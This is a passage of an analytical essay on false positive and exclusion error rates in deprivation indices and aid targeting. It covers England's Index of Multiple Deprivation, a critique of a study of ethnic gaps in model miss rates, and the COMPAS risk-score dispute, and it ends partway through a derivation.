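# False positive rates in algorithms that allocate public resources, and the harm of missing needy areas

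## How areas are classified as needy and how the errors are counted

Governments and aid agencies rarely have enough money to help every place that could use it, so they try to identify the places that need it most. A common method is to combine figures on income, work, health or housing into a score, and give money or services to the places whose scores meet a cutoff for need. Every such method misses some needy areas, which then get nothing (under-identification), and selects some areas that are not needy, which get help meant for others (over-identification).

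The false positive rate (FPR), one of the most common error rates, is the share of truly negative cases that a classifier labels positive. Its meaning here depends on which class the analyst codes as positive. If "deprived" is positive, the FPR is the share of non-deprived areas that the system wrongly identifies as deprived. If "not deprived" is positive, it is the share of deprived areas that the system misses. Researchers use both codings, so a reader who overlooks the choice can mistake a finding about missed areas for one about waste.

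### From data to money

England's official measure of neighbourhood need is the Index of Multiple Deprivation. The government's statistical release, *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), ranks 33,755 small areas with about 1,500 residents each. The index has seven weighted parts: income and employment (22.5% each), education and health (13.5% each), and crime, access to housing and services, and the living environment (9.3% each). Noble, McLennan and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *The English Indices of Deprivation 2025*. They chose indicators for each part and used a statistical technique called shrinkage to make unreliable figures for very small areas more reliable. They then combined the indicators, ranked the areas on each part, put the ranks on a common scale and added them up using the weights above.

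The index ranks areas by deprivation. According to the release, there is "no definitive threshold" above which an area counts as deprived, so whoever uses the index has to set one.

The UK government's Pride in Place Programme gives selected neighbourhoods up to £20 million each over ten years. *Pride in Place Programme* (2026), a methodology note from March 2026, explains how officials picked 40 more neighbourhoods in England. They started with 6,856 areas, each made up of several of the index's small areas, and gave each a score for deprivation and a score for community need, which includes poor access to services and low civic participation. They standardised both scores (subtracted the national mean and divided by the standard deviation), added them with equal weight and ranked the areas. They then removed every area in a parliamentary constituency that already had money from the programme,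 and every area outside the fifth of local authorities where the fewest residents agreed that neighbours pull together. They chose the 40 remaining areas with the highest need, taking at most one per constituency.

The number of places determines the cut-off here, rather than a fixed level of need. The cut-off falls at the fortieth eligible area, and would be lower if there were money for 60.

Which areas are selected also depends on how the formula weights each measure. *Pride in Place Programme phase 2* gives three formulas for the programme's previous round. England weighted deprivation and community need equally, Scotland gave community need three quarters of the weight, and Wales gave half the weight to each local authority's share of the country's most deprived neighbourhoods. Geographic caps also affect the selection. Blackpool has seven of the ten most deprived small areas in England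 on the 2025 index, but only one neighbourhood among the 146 English places of that round and none among the 40 that followed. The caps exclude some of the neediest places by design, which is an error if the programme is meant only to reach those places, but not if it is also meant to spread the money.

Programmes that choose households often work similarly. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, describe the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from traits officials can verify. The formula's weights come from a regression of income or spending on those traits in a household survey. Officials then apply the weights to everyone who might qualify and use the resulting scores to decide whom to enrol.

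### Why an index with a cut-off is a classifier

The regression behind a proxy means test learns its weights from data, whereas the makers of the English index chose theirs. The vocabulary of machine learning applies to both, because a classifier does not have to be learned from data. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, defines a classifier as any function that uses what we can observe about a case to guess something we cannot. Their example is the body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. A rule that treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is a classifier, though possibly a poor one, even though nobody trained it. A deprivation index with a cutoff is a classifier in the same sense.

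Another chapter of the book, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, counts hand-written rules for benefit eligibility as automated decision making, although machine learning has "no obvious role" in them. So we can ask how often a hand-built index is wrong, and about whom, just as we can for a neural network.

Wrong compared with what, though? If "deprived" simply means "in the top tenth of the index", the index cannot be mistaken. To count errors an analyst needs a separate measure of need to stand for the truth, and the count can change a lot with the measure. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, has a clear example. It compares one ranking of households with two definitions of who is in need, one from a food-security classification and one from a low score on a survey of what households eat. In data from Kismayo in Somalia, the ranking missed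 35% of needy households on the food-security definition and 18% on the diet definition. In data from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh it missed 75% and 49%. (In all four comparisons the number of households selected equalled the number in need.)

A deprivation index can also serve as the ground truth against which errors are counted. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Cross-sectoral Intersecting Discrepancies within Multiple Groups Using Latent Class Analysis*, trained a model on census data to predict which areas the 2019 English index ranks as deprived. Their error rates measure how well the model reproduces the index, not whether the index classifies the areas correctly.

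According to the statistical release for the 2025 index, many deprived people live in areas that are not deprived. Deprived areas also contain many people who are not deprived. A programme could therefore label every area correctly and still miss many people in need, and no area-level error rate would count them.

### The four outcomes

Suppose we know the true status of 100 areas, of which 40 are deprived and 60 are not. A ministry applies its index and cut-off, misses 10 of the deprived areas, and wrongly labels 6 of the others as deprived.

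| | Labelled deprived | Labelled not deprived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly deprived | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Truly not deprived | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Most rates in the literature are one cell of this table divided by one of its totals, and most of the confusion about them arises because the choice of total varies.

The miss rate is the share of truly deprived areas that the ministry labelled not deprived, which here is 10 of 40, or 25%. Social policy researchers call this the exclusion error. Recall is the share of truly deprived areas that the programme selects, here 75%. The ministry also labelled 6 of the 60 areas that are not deprived as deprived, a false positive rate of 10%.

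The inclusion error usually has the same numerator, 6 areas, but a different denominator. It is the share of *selected* areas that are not needy, here 6 of 36, or about 17%. Its complement is precision, here about 83%. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, treats "poor" as the positive class. It defines the exclusion error as false negatives divided by all poor households, and the inclusion error as false positives divided by all households classified as poor. The exclusion error is therefore the false negative rate (FNR), the share of truly positive cases that a classifier labels negative. The inclusion error is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but they are different measures.

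The difference can be very large when few people are in need. In the Cox's Bazar data in *AllotNet*, 105 households are needy under the food-security definition, and the programme selects 15% of all households. The published rates imply that the ranking selected about 508 of roughly 3,400 households, and that around 448 of those selected were not in need. Those 448 are 88% of the selected households, which is the inclusion error, but only about 14% of all households not in need.

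Overall accuracy is less useful than any of these. The ministry labelled 84 of the 100 areas correctly. If it had labelled every area "not deprived", it would still have got 60 correct, but all 40 deprived areas would have gone without help.

### Swapping the positive class

Nothing so far has required us to decide which label is positive. The words "false positive" and "false negative" do require it, and this is what happens to them when the ministry's statistician changes the coding:

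| Areas | Number | If "deprived" is positive | If "not deprived" is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived, labelled deprived | 30 | true positives | true negatives |
| Deprived, labelled not deprived | 10 | false negatives | false positives |
| Not deprived, labelled deprived | 6 | false positives | false negatives |
| Not deprived, labelled not deprived | 54 | true negatives | true positives |
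| False positive rate | | 6 of 60 = 10% | 10 of 40 = 25% |
| False negative rate | | 10 of 40 = 25% | 6 of 60 = 10% |

No area has moved, and no area gains or loses a pound. The two rates have traded names.

Either class can be coded as positive. The Indonesian study codes "poor" as positive, which is the usual choice when the aim is to find people to help. Yuan and colleagues coded the more deprived half of areas as 0 and the less deprived half as 1, so their false positive rate is the share of deprived areas that the model predicted to be not deprived. They focus on this rate because a group with a high rate may not get the attention it needs when the government allocates resources. If they had coded deprived areas as 1, the false negative rate would measure the same errors.

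Swapping which label counts as positive changes the value of precision, not only its name. Computer scientists define precision as the share of positive labels that are correct. That share is 30 of 36 (83%) if "deprived" is positive and 54 of 64 (84%) if "not deprived" is positive. The second figure measures how far one can trust a label of "not deprived". The two figures are close here, but they need not be.

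### When exclusion and inclusion errors are equal

Write N for the number of areas truly in need, S for the number selected, and H for the number that are both. Then:

exclusion error = (N − H) / N

inclusion error = (S − H) / S

If S equals N, the two formulas give the same result, because each place that goes to an area not in need leaves one needy area without a place. In the ministry's case S is 36 and N is 40, so the errors differ. If the ministry had four more places, and three went to deprived areas and one did not, it would miss 7 deprived areas and wrongly include 7 others. Both errors would then be 7 of 40, or 17.5%. The error rate among areas that are not deprived would be 7 of 60, which need not equal the other two.

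When a programme has far fewer places than there are households in need, the exclusion error is hard to interpret as a measure of targeting. In the Kismayo data, 641 households were in need by the diet definition, and the exclusion error was 75% when 15% of households were selected. The published rates imply that only about 173 households were selected, so even a perfect ranking would have missed 468 of the 641, or 73%. Nearly all of the error therefore came from the size of the programme. When the number selected matched the number in need, exclusion and inclusion errors were both 18%. An exclusion error reported without the number of places may reflect the budget more than the formula.

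### What each error does, and where to draw the line

A needy area that is missed goes without the aid it should have had, while the effect of wrongly including an area depends on the budget. The World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* contrasts two situations. If the budget is too small to reach all the poor, money given to non-poor recipients could have gone to poor ones, so reducing inclusion errors can also reduce exclusion errors. If the budget already covers everyone in need, removing a non-poor recipient saves money but does not in itself reach anyone the programme missed.

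A ministry that is free to set its cut-off can trade one error for the other. Suppose it can estimate the probability *p* that an area is deprived, and that a miss does harm *m* and a wrongful inclusion does harm *w*. Leaving the area out has an expected harm of *p* × *m*, and including it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *w*. Including it is therefore less harmful in expectation when *p* is greater than *w* / (*w* + *m*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the cut-off is one half, the standard result in *Classification*. If a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, the cut-off is one quarter, and the ministry should fund many areas that are probably not deprived. The ministry cannot use this calculation when the budget fixes the number of places, because that number already determines the cut-off.

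All of these counts treat every error of a given type as equally serious, and the World Bank's authors object to that. If a programme aims at the poorest 20%, confusing someone at the 19th percentile with someone at the 21st hardly matters, while confusing someone at the 5th with someone at the 60th matters a great deal. A yes-or-no count gives both mistakes the same weight, and mistakes close to the line are much more common. The objection seems arithmetically right to me, and it applies to every rate in this section.

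### Comparing error rates between groups

The ministry's 25% miss rate is an average, and an average can hide a difference between groups. Suppose that 45 of the 100 areas are urban and 55 are rural, and that the errors fall like this:

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Deprived areas missed | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Areas not deprived, labelled deprived | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

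Researchers have proposed several tests of whether the index is fair to rural areas. In the usual notation, Y is the true class, Ŷ is the assigned label, A is the group, and 1 stands for the positive class.

**False positive rate parity** requires the FPR to be the same in every group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = urban) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = rural)

**Equal opportunity** requires the same of the true positive rate, the share of truly positive cases that get a positive label:

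Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = urban) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = rural)

**Equalised odds** requires both equations to hold. Among areas that are truly deprived, and separately among those that are not, the chance of being labelled deprived should be the same for every group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) explains that equal true positive rates are equivalent to equal false negative rates, since the two rates add up to one. Equalised odds therefore means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

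In the table, whether the index passes FPR parity or equal opportunity depends on which class is coded as positive. With "deprived" as positive, the FPR is 10% in both groups, so the index passes FPR parity, but it fails equal opportunity. With "not deprived" as positive, the FPR is 20% for urban areas and 33% for rural ones, so the index fails FPR parity, but it passes equal opportunity. It fails equalised odds under both codings, because that test requires both the FPR and the FNR to be equal across groups, and switching the positive class only swaps the two rates within each group.

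This makes it risky to apply equal opportunity to aid without checking the coding. Hardt and colleagues treat Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, and want people who would repay to have an equal chance of getting one. In an aid programme, the needy are the people with a claim to the benefit, so "needy" has to be the positive class to preserve the criterion's purpose. Equal opportunity then means equal miss rates. An analyst who took "advantaged" literally and coded the better-off areas as 1 would equalise over-identification instead.

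A simpler test, demographic parity, would require the ministry to select the same share of urban and rural areas. Hardt and colleagues reject it, partly because a perfect classifier fails it whenever the groups differ in the share of members who are truly positive. Here 56% of urban areas and 27% of rural areas are deprived, so a ministry that made no mistakes would fail. It would pass equalised odds, because its error rates would be zero in both groups. A ministry that labelled every area "not deprived" would also pass equalised odds, even though it would miss every needy area in both groups.

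Equal error rates do not guarantee equal harm. Ramnarayan argues that refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it does more harm if the applicant is poor than if they are rich, so a fair lender should make fewer such mistakes about the poor. Inness (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, discusses models that detect disaster damage in aerial photographs. Damage is the positive class, so a false negative is damage that officials never see and do not take into account when they allocate protection. If such a model missed slightly more damage in rich communities than in poor ones, equalised odds would require a correction in favour of the rich. Inness doubts that this is always ethical, and regards the choice of criterion as a decision for policy and society rather than for computer science alone.

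## England and Wales: deprived areas predicted to be not deprived

In a 2024 study, revised in 2025, Yuan and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University trained a model to predict the English deprivation index from census data. The model missed about one in eight deprived areas where fewer than a fifth of residents belonged to an ethnic minority, but fewer than one in a hundred where more than three fifths did.

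They conclude that such a model can treat areas with few minority residents unfairly. But deprived areas with few minority residents are also less severely deprived on average, and mild deprivation is harder to recognise. This probably explains part of the gap, though the published figures suggest it cannot explain all of it.

### The experiment

Yuan and colleagues could not get census records for individuals, so they worked with the small areas ranked by the 2019 English deprivation index. They used four questions from the 2021 census of England and Wales: type of central heating, general health, whether homes have enough bedrooms, and household deprivation. The labels came from the index, which sorts areas into ten equal groups, or deciles, with decile 1 the most deprived.

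They dropped every area that appeared in only one of the two datasets, which left 31,810. The 2019 index covers 32,844 areas, all in England. Wales has its own index, described in the Welsh Government's *Welsh Index of Multiple Deprivation (WIMD) 2025 technical report*. So although the census covered both countries, the error rates almost certainly describe only England.

The researchers counted deciles 1 to 5 as deprived and deciles 6 to 10 as not deprived. Because "not deprived" is their positive class, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of deprived areas predicted to be not deprived. They tracked this error because missing a deprived area could make its deprivation worse.

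The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Yuan and colleagues trained it on a random 80% of the areas, tested it on the other 20%, and did this ten times. They then compared the miss rate across five bands of areas:

| Minority ethnic share of residents | Areas | Share of areas that are deprived | Miss rate (their FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
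| 0–20% | 26,273 | 43.9% | 12.25% |
| 20–40% | 3,592 | 74.9% | 7.10% |
| 40–60% | 1,229 | 82.5% | 4.21% |
| 60–80% | 591 | 90.9% | 0.90% |
| 80–100% | 125 | 96.8% | 0% |

Yuan and colleagues' table gives a rate of 12.25% for the 0–20% band and zero for the 80–100% band, but one sentence of their text swaps the two figures. The sentence is evidently a slip, because their conclusion about areas with few minority residents only makes sense if the table is right. Anyone who quotes the sentence will report the reverse of the finding.

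### Small bands and a second run

The 0–20% band contains 82.59% of all areas, so the other bands are small. Yuan and colleagues point out that the zero in the 80–100% band may reflect a small number of test cases. A test set would contain about 24 deprived areas from that band, and over ten random splits, about 108 of the band's 121 deprived areas would be tested at least once. Finding no misses among 108 areas is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 2.7%. The true rate may therefore not be zero, but a true rate of 12% would be very unlikely to produce no misses by chance. The 60–80% band has 537 deprived areas and a rate below 1%, so the gap does not depend on the smallest band.

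To deal with the imbalance, the researchers sorted the areas by minority share, split them into five equal-sized groups and reran the test. They also added a neural network (a multilayer perceptron).

| Group | Minority ethnic share | Miss rate, logistic regression | Miss rate, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.96% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 0.96–2.33% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 2.33–6.16% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
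| 4 | 6.16–17.34% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 17.34–95.02% | 6.2% | 5.3% |

The result also held in random samples of 80% and 90% of the data. Group 5 always had the lowest miss rate, between 4.7% and 6.4%, while the other groups ranged from 8.7% to 14.6%. The order of groups 1 to 4 means little, because their rates differed by about as much as the results varied between repeats.

The second run shows that neither tiny groups nor the choice of logistic regression causes the gap. But it uses the same areas and labels as the first run, so it is not independent evidence. Group 5 consists of the four upper bands from the first run and roughly 800 areas from the lowest one. The pooled miss rate for those four bands is 5.5%, so 6.2% in group 5 is about what we should expect.

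### The error rate they left out

Yuan and colleagues do not report the false negative rate (FNR), which under their coding is the share of non-deprived areas that the model predicted to be deprived. The model fails equalised odds as a strict test because its FPRs are unequal, but without the FNRs we cannot tell whether those are unequal too, or which areas the model serves worse overall.

The missing FNR matters most in the bands with the lowest miss rates. Those low rates could come from a model that identifies deprived areas very well, or from one that labels almost every area in these bands as deprived. Few areas in these bands are not deprived: 4 of 125 in the 80–100% band and 54 of 591 in the 60–80% band. In the 80–100% band, a rule that labelled every area "deprived" would have an FPR of zero and would be right 97% of the time, but its FNR would be 100%.

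### The discrepancy measure

The error rates are a secondary part of the study, which is mainly about a measure of how much the circumstances of different groups differ. Yuan and colleagues call this measure "discrepancy" and propose it as a check on data that could warn of unfairness.

The calculation starts with latent class analysis, a statistical technique that sorts cases into hidden classes, each with its own typical pattern of answers. If *c* is a class and *q* a set of answers, the model is

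p(c, q) = p(c) × p(q | c)

That is, the probability that an area belongs to a class and gives certain answers is the size of the class times the probability of those answers within it. Yuan and colleagues then work out what share of each group's areas falls in each class. These shares form a list of numbers, or vector, **r** for each group. The discrepancy between groups *e* and *f* is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors:

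Δ = 1 − (**r**ₑ · **r**f) / (‖**r**ₑ‖ ‖**r**f‖)

The discrepancy is 0 if the two groups have the same proportions of their areas in each class, and 1 if they have no class in common. For example, if one group has 60%, 30% and 10% of its areas in three classes and the other has 10%, 30% and 60%, the numerator of the fraction is 0.21 and the denominator is 0.46. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives a discrepancy of about 0.54.

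It is 0.93 between the 0–20% and 80–100% bands, the largest value for any pair, and these two bands also have the largest gap in false positive rate. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model may have difficulty learning equally well from two very different parts of a dataset.

I doubt this explanation, because the 0–20% band supplies more than four fifths of the training data and still has the highest miss rate. If the model had learned mainly from the majority, we would expect it to do worse on the other bands. The discrepancy between two groups is also the same whichever comes first, so we cannot use it to tell which group a model will miss more often.

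In the second run, the discrepancy between groups also poorly predicts the gap in their miss rates. With logistic regression, groups 1 and 4 have a discrepancy of 0.57, but their miss rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points. Groups 4 and 5 have a smaller discrepancy, 0.40, yet their miss rates differ by 6.1 points.

A more basic problem is that a difference in deprivation between two bands can produce a gap in miss rates by itself. To validate the measure, Yuan and colleagues calculated a second set of discrepancies from the share of each band's areas in each deprivation decile, and found a correlation of 0.98 with the first set. (There are only ten distinct pairs of bands, so the tiny p-value they report overstates the evidence.) They take the correlation as a sign that the measure is reliable, but it also means that pairs of bands with a large discrepancy differ greatly in deprivation.

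### How severity can produce a gap

Suppose a model misses 30% of mildly deprived areas and 2% of severely deprived ones, and that these rates are the same in two groups. The groups differ only in how many areas of each kind they have:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly deprived areas | 200 (60 missed) | 200 (60 missed) |
| Severely deprived areas | 100 (2 missed) | 600 (12 missed) |
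| All deprived areas | 300 (62 missed) | 800 (72 missed) |
| Miss rate | 20.7% | 9.0% |

The miss rate in group A is more than twice that in group B, even though the model is equally likely to miss equally deprived areas in either group. In this example, the model misses 30% of mildly deprived areas and 2% of more deprived ones. Mildly deprived areas make up two thirds of the deprived areas in group A but only one quarter of those in group B. Whether such a gap is unfair is a separate question, and one that is central to the dispute over criminal risk scores.

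Group B also has more missed areas than group A, 72 against 62, despite its lower rate. An official who wanted to find as many of them as possible would start with group B, but might wrongly start with group A if they looked only at the rates.

The miss rate counts only deprived areas, so adding non-deprived areas to either group would not change it. The base rate, the share of a group that is truly needy, is therefore not part of the calculation. It still matters because base rates tend to be higher where need is more severe. If need is higher throughout a group, more of its areas cross the cut-off, and those already past it lie further beyond it.

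The English data fit this pattern. The share of areas that are deprived rises from 44% in the band with the lowest minority share to 97% in the band with the highest. Among deprived areas, the share in decile 1, the most deprived, rises from 20% to 43% between the same bands.

Mild deprivation is also likely to be hard to detect in this experiment because Yuan and colleagues split the ranking in the middle, while the makers of the index designed it to separate the most deprived areas from one another. Before they combine the seven parts of the index, the makers rescale the ranks so that the most deprived tenth of areas take values between 50 and 100, and the other nine tenths share the values from 0 to 50. Differences around the middle of the ranking are therefore less well defined, and some of the model's "misses" may be areas that a slightly different index would have placed in decile 6.

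### How much of the gap severity explains

Yuan and colleagues publish the mix of deciles in each band, so we can roughly test the severity explanation. We assume that each decile has the same miss rate in every band. The explanation then works best if all the misses are in decile 5, because that decile's share of deprived areas falls most sharply as the minority share rises.

Decile 5 makes up 22.9% of the deprived areas in the 0–20% band. To produce the band's 12.25% miss rate from this decile alone, the model would have to miss 53.6% of the decile's areas. In the 60–80% band, decile 5 makes up only 8.9% of the deprived areas, so missing 53.6% of them would give a miss rate of 4.8%, but the reported rate is 0.9%.

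It is more realistic to assume that the miss rate falls gradually, for example from 35% in decile 5 to 15%, 5%, 1% and 0% in deciles 4 to 1. These made-up rates also reproduce the figure for the 0–20% band, but they leave more of the gap unexplained:

| Minority ethnic share | Predicted miss rate if all misses are in decile 5 | Predicted miss rate if misses fall gradually | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
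| 0–20% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 12.3% |
| 20–40% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| 40–60% | 5.7% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| 60–80% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 80–100% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 0% |

The reported rates are below the lowest predictions in all four upper bands. In the 20–40% and 80–100% bands, the difference from the lowest prediction could be due to chance. The difference is much larger in the 60–80% band, where the lowest prediction amounts to about 26 missed areas out of 537 and the reported rate to about 5. Severity, at least as deciles measure it, can explain much of the gap but probably not all of it.

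The choice of census questions is one possible reason for the remainder. Whether homes have enough bedrooms is one of the model's four inputs, but overcrowding has a small weight in the index. According to *English indices of deprivation 2025*, 5.0% of urban households have too few bedrooms, compared with 1.4% of rural ones. Areas with large minority populations are mostly urban, so the model may rate them as more deprived than other areas in the same decile. If so, it should also wrongly label more of the better-off areas in these bands as deprived, which the missing FNR would show.

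Another possibility is that the model misses some areas because the census does not ask about the problems they have. This happened in a study of Bristol and the surrounding authorities by Goo (2023), in *Data-Driven Socio-Economic Deprivation Prediction via Dimensionality Reduction*. Goo reduced 1,450 census variables to a few underlying patterns and used one of them to predict deprivation. Of the 52 local areas that belonged to the most deprived tenth in England, the model found 38 and missed 14, or 27%. ("Deprived" is the positive class here, so these are false negatives.)

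Only some of the missed areas were close to the cut-off. The census has no questions about crime, house prices or the local environment, all of which count towards the index. One missed area ranked 26th of the region's 667 areas for overall deprivation, first for crime and eighth for living environment. Averaging also hid some deprivation. The model scored 20 of the 84 smaller census areas within the 14 missed areas as deprived.

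Yuan and colleagues' model has the same limitation. If deprivation in areas with few minority residents more often takes forms that the four questions do not cover, the model will miss more of those areas in every decile.

These explanations could be tested with the existing predictions. The most useful result would be a table of miss rates by decile and band together, with the number of areas in each cell. If severity explained everything, the rates within each decile would be the same across bands. Applying each band's five decile rates to the same national mix of deciles would also show how much of the gap remained. Reporting the FNR for each band, and separating urban from rural areas, would help test whether the model simply tends to label urban minority areas as deprived.

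### How the index guides funding

Few programmes define deprivation as broadly as Yuan and colleagues do. Noble and colleagues note that users often treat the most deprived 10% or 20% of areas as highly deprived. A programme with such a cut-off would not fund an area in decile 5 even if the model labelled it correctly. If most of the model's misses are in decile 5, they would therefore do little harm. Missing an area in decile 1 could harm it greatly, but the published error rates do not separate misses in decile 1 from those in decile 5.

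Not all funding depends on a cut-off. The *Foundation formula technical note* describes part of the system for dividing money between English councils. This part uses each council's average index score, weighted by the population of its small areas. An error in one neighbourhood's score changes the council's average slightly, but the council does not lose all its funding. In the Pride in Place Programme, by contrast, a neighbourhood just below the last funded place gets none of the £20 million.

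The settlement for councils announced in February 2026 is worth around £78 billion, and the latest index is part of the evidence for dividing it, according to the government press release *Communities set to benefit from fairer funding*. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reported in *Government confirms big redistribution of funding* (2025) that overall council funding would rise by 16% in cash terms over three years. Core funding for the most deprived tenth of areas would rise by 22.6%.

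The index also affects schools and policing. Noble and colleagues report that the Department for Education uses the share of children in income-deprived families in its formulas for schools and for pupils with high needs. The Home Office has used the index to assess demand for policing.

Officials can miss a district's deprivation entirely because of how they summarise data from its small areas. Noble and colleagues compare Torridge, a rural district in Devon, with Swale in Kent. By the average rank of their small areas, Torridge is the 54th most deprived district in England and Swale the 59th. But none of Torridge's small areas are in the most deprived tenth nationally, so by that measure it ties for least deprived, while Swale is again 59th. If a fund supported only areas in the most deprived tenth, nowhere in Torridge would qualify.

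To soften this effect, the makers of the index also publish a measure called "extent". People in the most deprived tenth of areas count fully towards it. For people in the next two tenths, the weight falls from 0.95 just past the first tenth to 0.05 at the thirtieth percentile. Torridge ranks 152nd on this measure and Swale 81st.

### What the 2025 index changed

In October 2025, the government replaced the 2019 index, which had supplied the labels for Yuan and colleagues' experiment. McLennan, Noble and colleagues (2025) write in *The English Indices of Deprivation 2025 Technical Report* that the seven parts of the index and their weights stayed the same, but the number of indicators rose from 39 to 55, of which 20 are new.

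The treatment of housing costs changed the most in principle. The 2019 index counted families claiming tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes, as income deprived if their income *before* housing costs was below 60% of the national median. The 2025 index uses 70% of the median *after* housing costs. It applies this test to working families on Universal Credit, which has replaced most older benefits, and to certain families who claim Housing Benefit or tax credits. Families on means-tested out-of-work benefits count as income deprived without a further income test.

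For a working family on Universal Credit, officials add up earnings and benefits, leave out payments for disability or caring, subtract the family's actual housing costs, adjust for family size, and compare the result with the threshold. Tax credit records do not include housing costs, so for families on tax credits, officials use the average for the same type of family on Universal Credit in the same small area.

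Suppose two families of the same size each have £2,000 a month, but one pays £600 in rent and the other £1,300. Their incomes are the same before housing costs. After housing costs they have £1,400 and £700 left, so if the threshold were £1,000, only the second family would count as income deprived. McLennan and colleagues write that earlier teams had tried to switch to measuring income after housing costs but lacked reliable data on those costs.

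The old method was likely to understate poverty where rents are high. In the 2025 figures, seven of the twenty districts with the highest share of income-deprived residents are London boroughs, including Tower Hamlets (40.1%), Hackney (40.0%) and Newham (39.0%). Employment deprivation does not depend on rent, and none of the twenty districts with the most of it are in London.

This may also have affected the gap that Yuan and colleagues found, because many areas with large minority populations are in London. If the 2019 index understated poverty there, a London area that still ranked in decile 5 was probably worse off than a decile 5 area elsewhere, and so easier for a model to recognise. The same flaw could have made the model look wrong when it labelled a London area in decile 6 as deprived. Retraining and retesting the model with labels from the 2025 index would show how large this effect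 is.

The 2025 index also changed how it applies shrinkage, which moves the figures for very small areas towards the average of a larger group. The 2019 index used the average of the whole local authority, so a poor neighbourhood in a well-off district could look less poor than it was. For most indicators, the 2025 index instead uses the average of similar neighbourhoods within the authority.

Of the areas in the most deprived tenth in 2025, 82% were also there in 2019. If we take the 2025 index as the truth, the 2019 index missed the other 18%, a higher miss rate than in any of Yuan and colleagues' bands. The comparison is loose because the cut-offs differ and some areas really did become poorer or better off. Of the 592 areas that left the most deprived tenth, 540 moved only to the next decile.

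### Poor people outside deprived areas

Most income-deprived people in England, about 59% or nearly 8 million, live outside the most deprived fifth of areas. Noble and colleagues find that 47.9% of people in the most deprived fifth are income deprived, compared with 23.2% in England as a whole. These areas contain about 20% of the population, or 11.5 million people, so they are home to only about 41% of all income-deprived people.

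A wider definition of a deprived area reaches more of them, but it also includes more people who are not income deprived. These estimates follow from the figures that Noble and colleagues publish:

| Areas counted as deprived | Income-deprived people living outside them | Residents inside who are not income deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Most deprived 10% | about 76% | 45% |
| Most deprived 20% | about 59% | 52% |
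| Most deprived 50% | about 25% | about 65% |

The last row uses the same definition as Yuan and colleagues. Even if their model had made no mistakes, about a quarter of income-deprived people would have lived in areas it labelled "not deprived". The true number of poor people outside deprived areas may be higher, because the index identifies income deprivation mainly through benefit claims and so leaves out poor people who do not claim.

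The problem is worse in the countryside. According to the statistical release for the 2025 index, 25.0% of urban residents are income deprived, less than twice the rural rate of 14.1%. But urban areas are nine times as likely as rural areas to be in the most deprived tenth (11.7% compared with 1.3%). Poor people in the countryside more often live among people who are not poor, so a programme that selects only the most deprived areas will reach few of them.

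## Criminal risk scores: are unequal false positive rates unfair?

False positive rates became a popular test of fairness because of a dispute about criminal justice. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that a commercial risk score called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Officials in Broward County, Florida, mainly used the score to decide whom to release before trial. Researchers have since applied the arguments from that dispute to many other systems, but some of those arguments support the opposite conclusion when a high score brings help instead of detention.

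ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched defendants' scores from 2013 and 2014 to criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. A false positive is therefore a defendant who scored 5 or more but was not arrested again within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
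|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher COMPAS score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score was equally reliable for both groups. About six in ten defendants with higher scores reoffended, whether they were Black or white. Both sides were right about the numbers, but ProPublica divided the false positives by everyone who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's measure divides them by everyone with a higher score.

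*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces a processing error in ProPublica's data that raised the share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts precision, but it does not settle the dispute because it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Differences in criminal records do not explain the whole gap between Black and white defendants either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

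### Why precision and error rates conflict

Chouldechova used an identity to show that a better score usually could not have satisfied both sides. The identity takes three steps to derive, starting with a group of *N* people or areas, of which a share *p* belong to the positive class.

1. The classifier finds a share 1 − FNR of the positives, so the number of true positives is *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR).
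2. For each true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives, so multiplying by that fraction gives the number of false positives.
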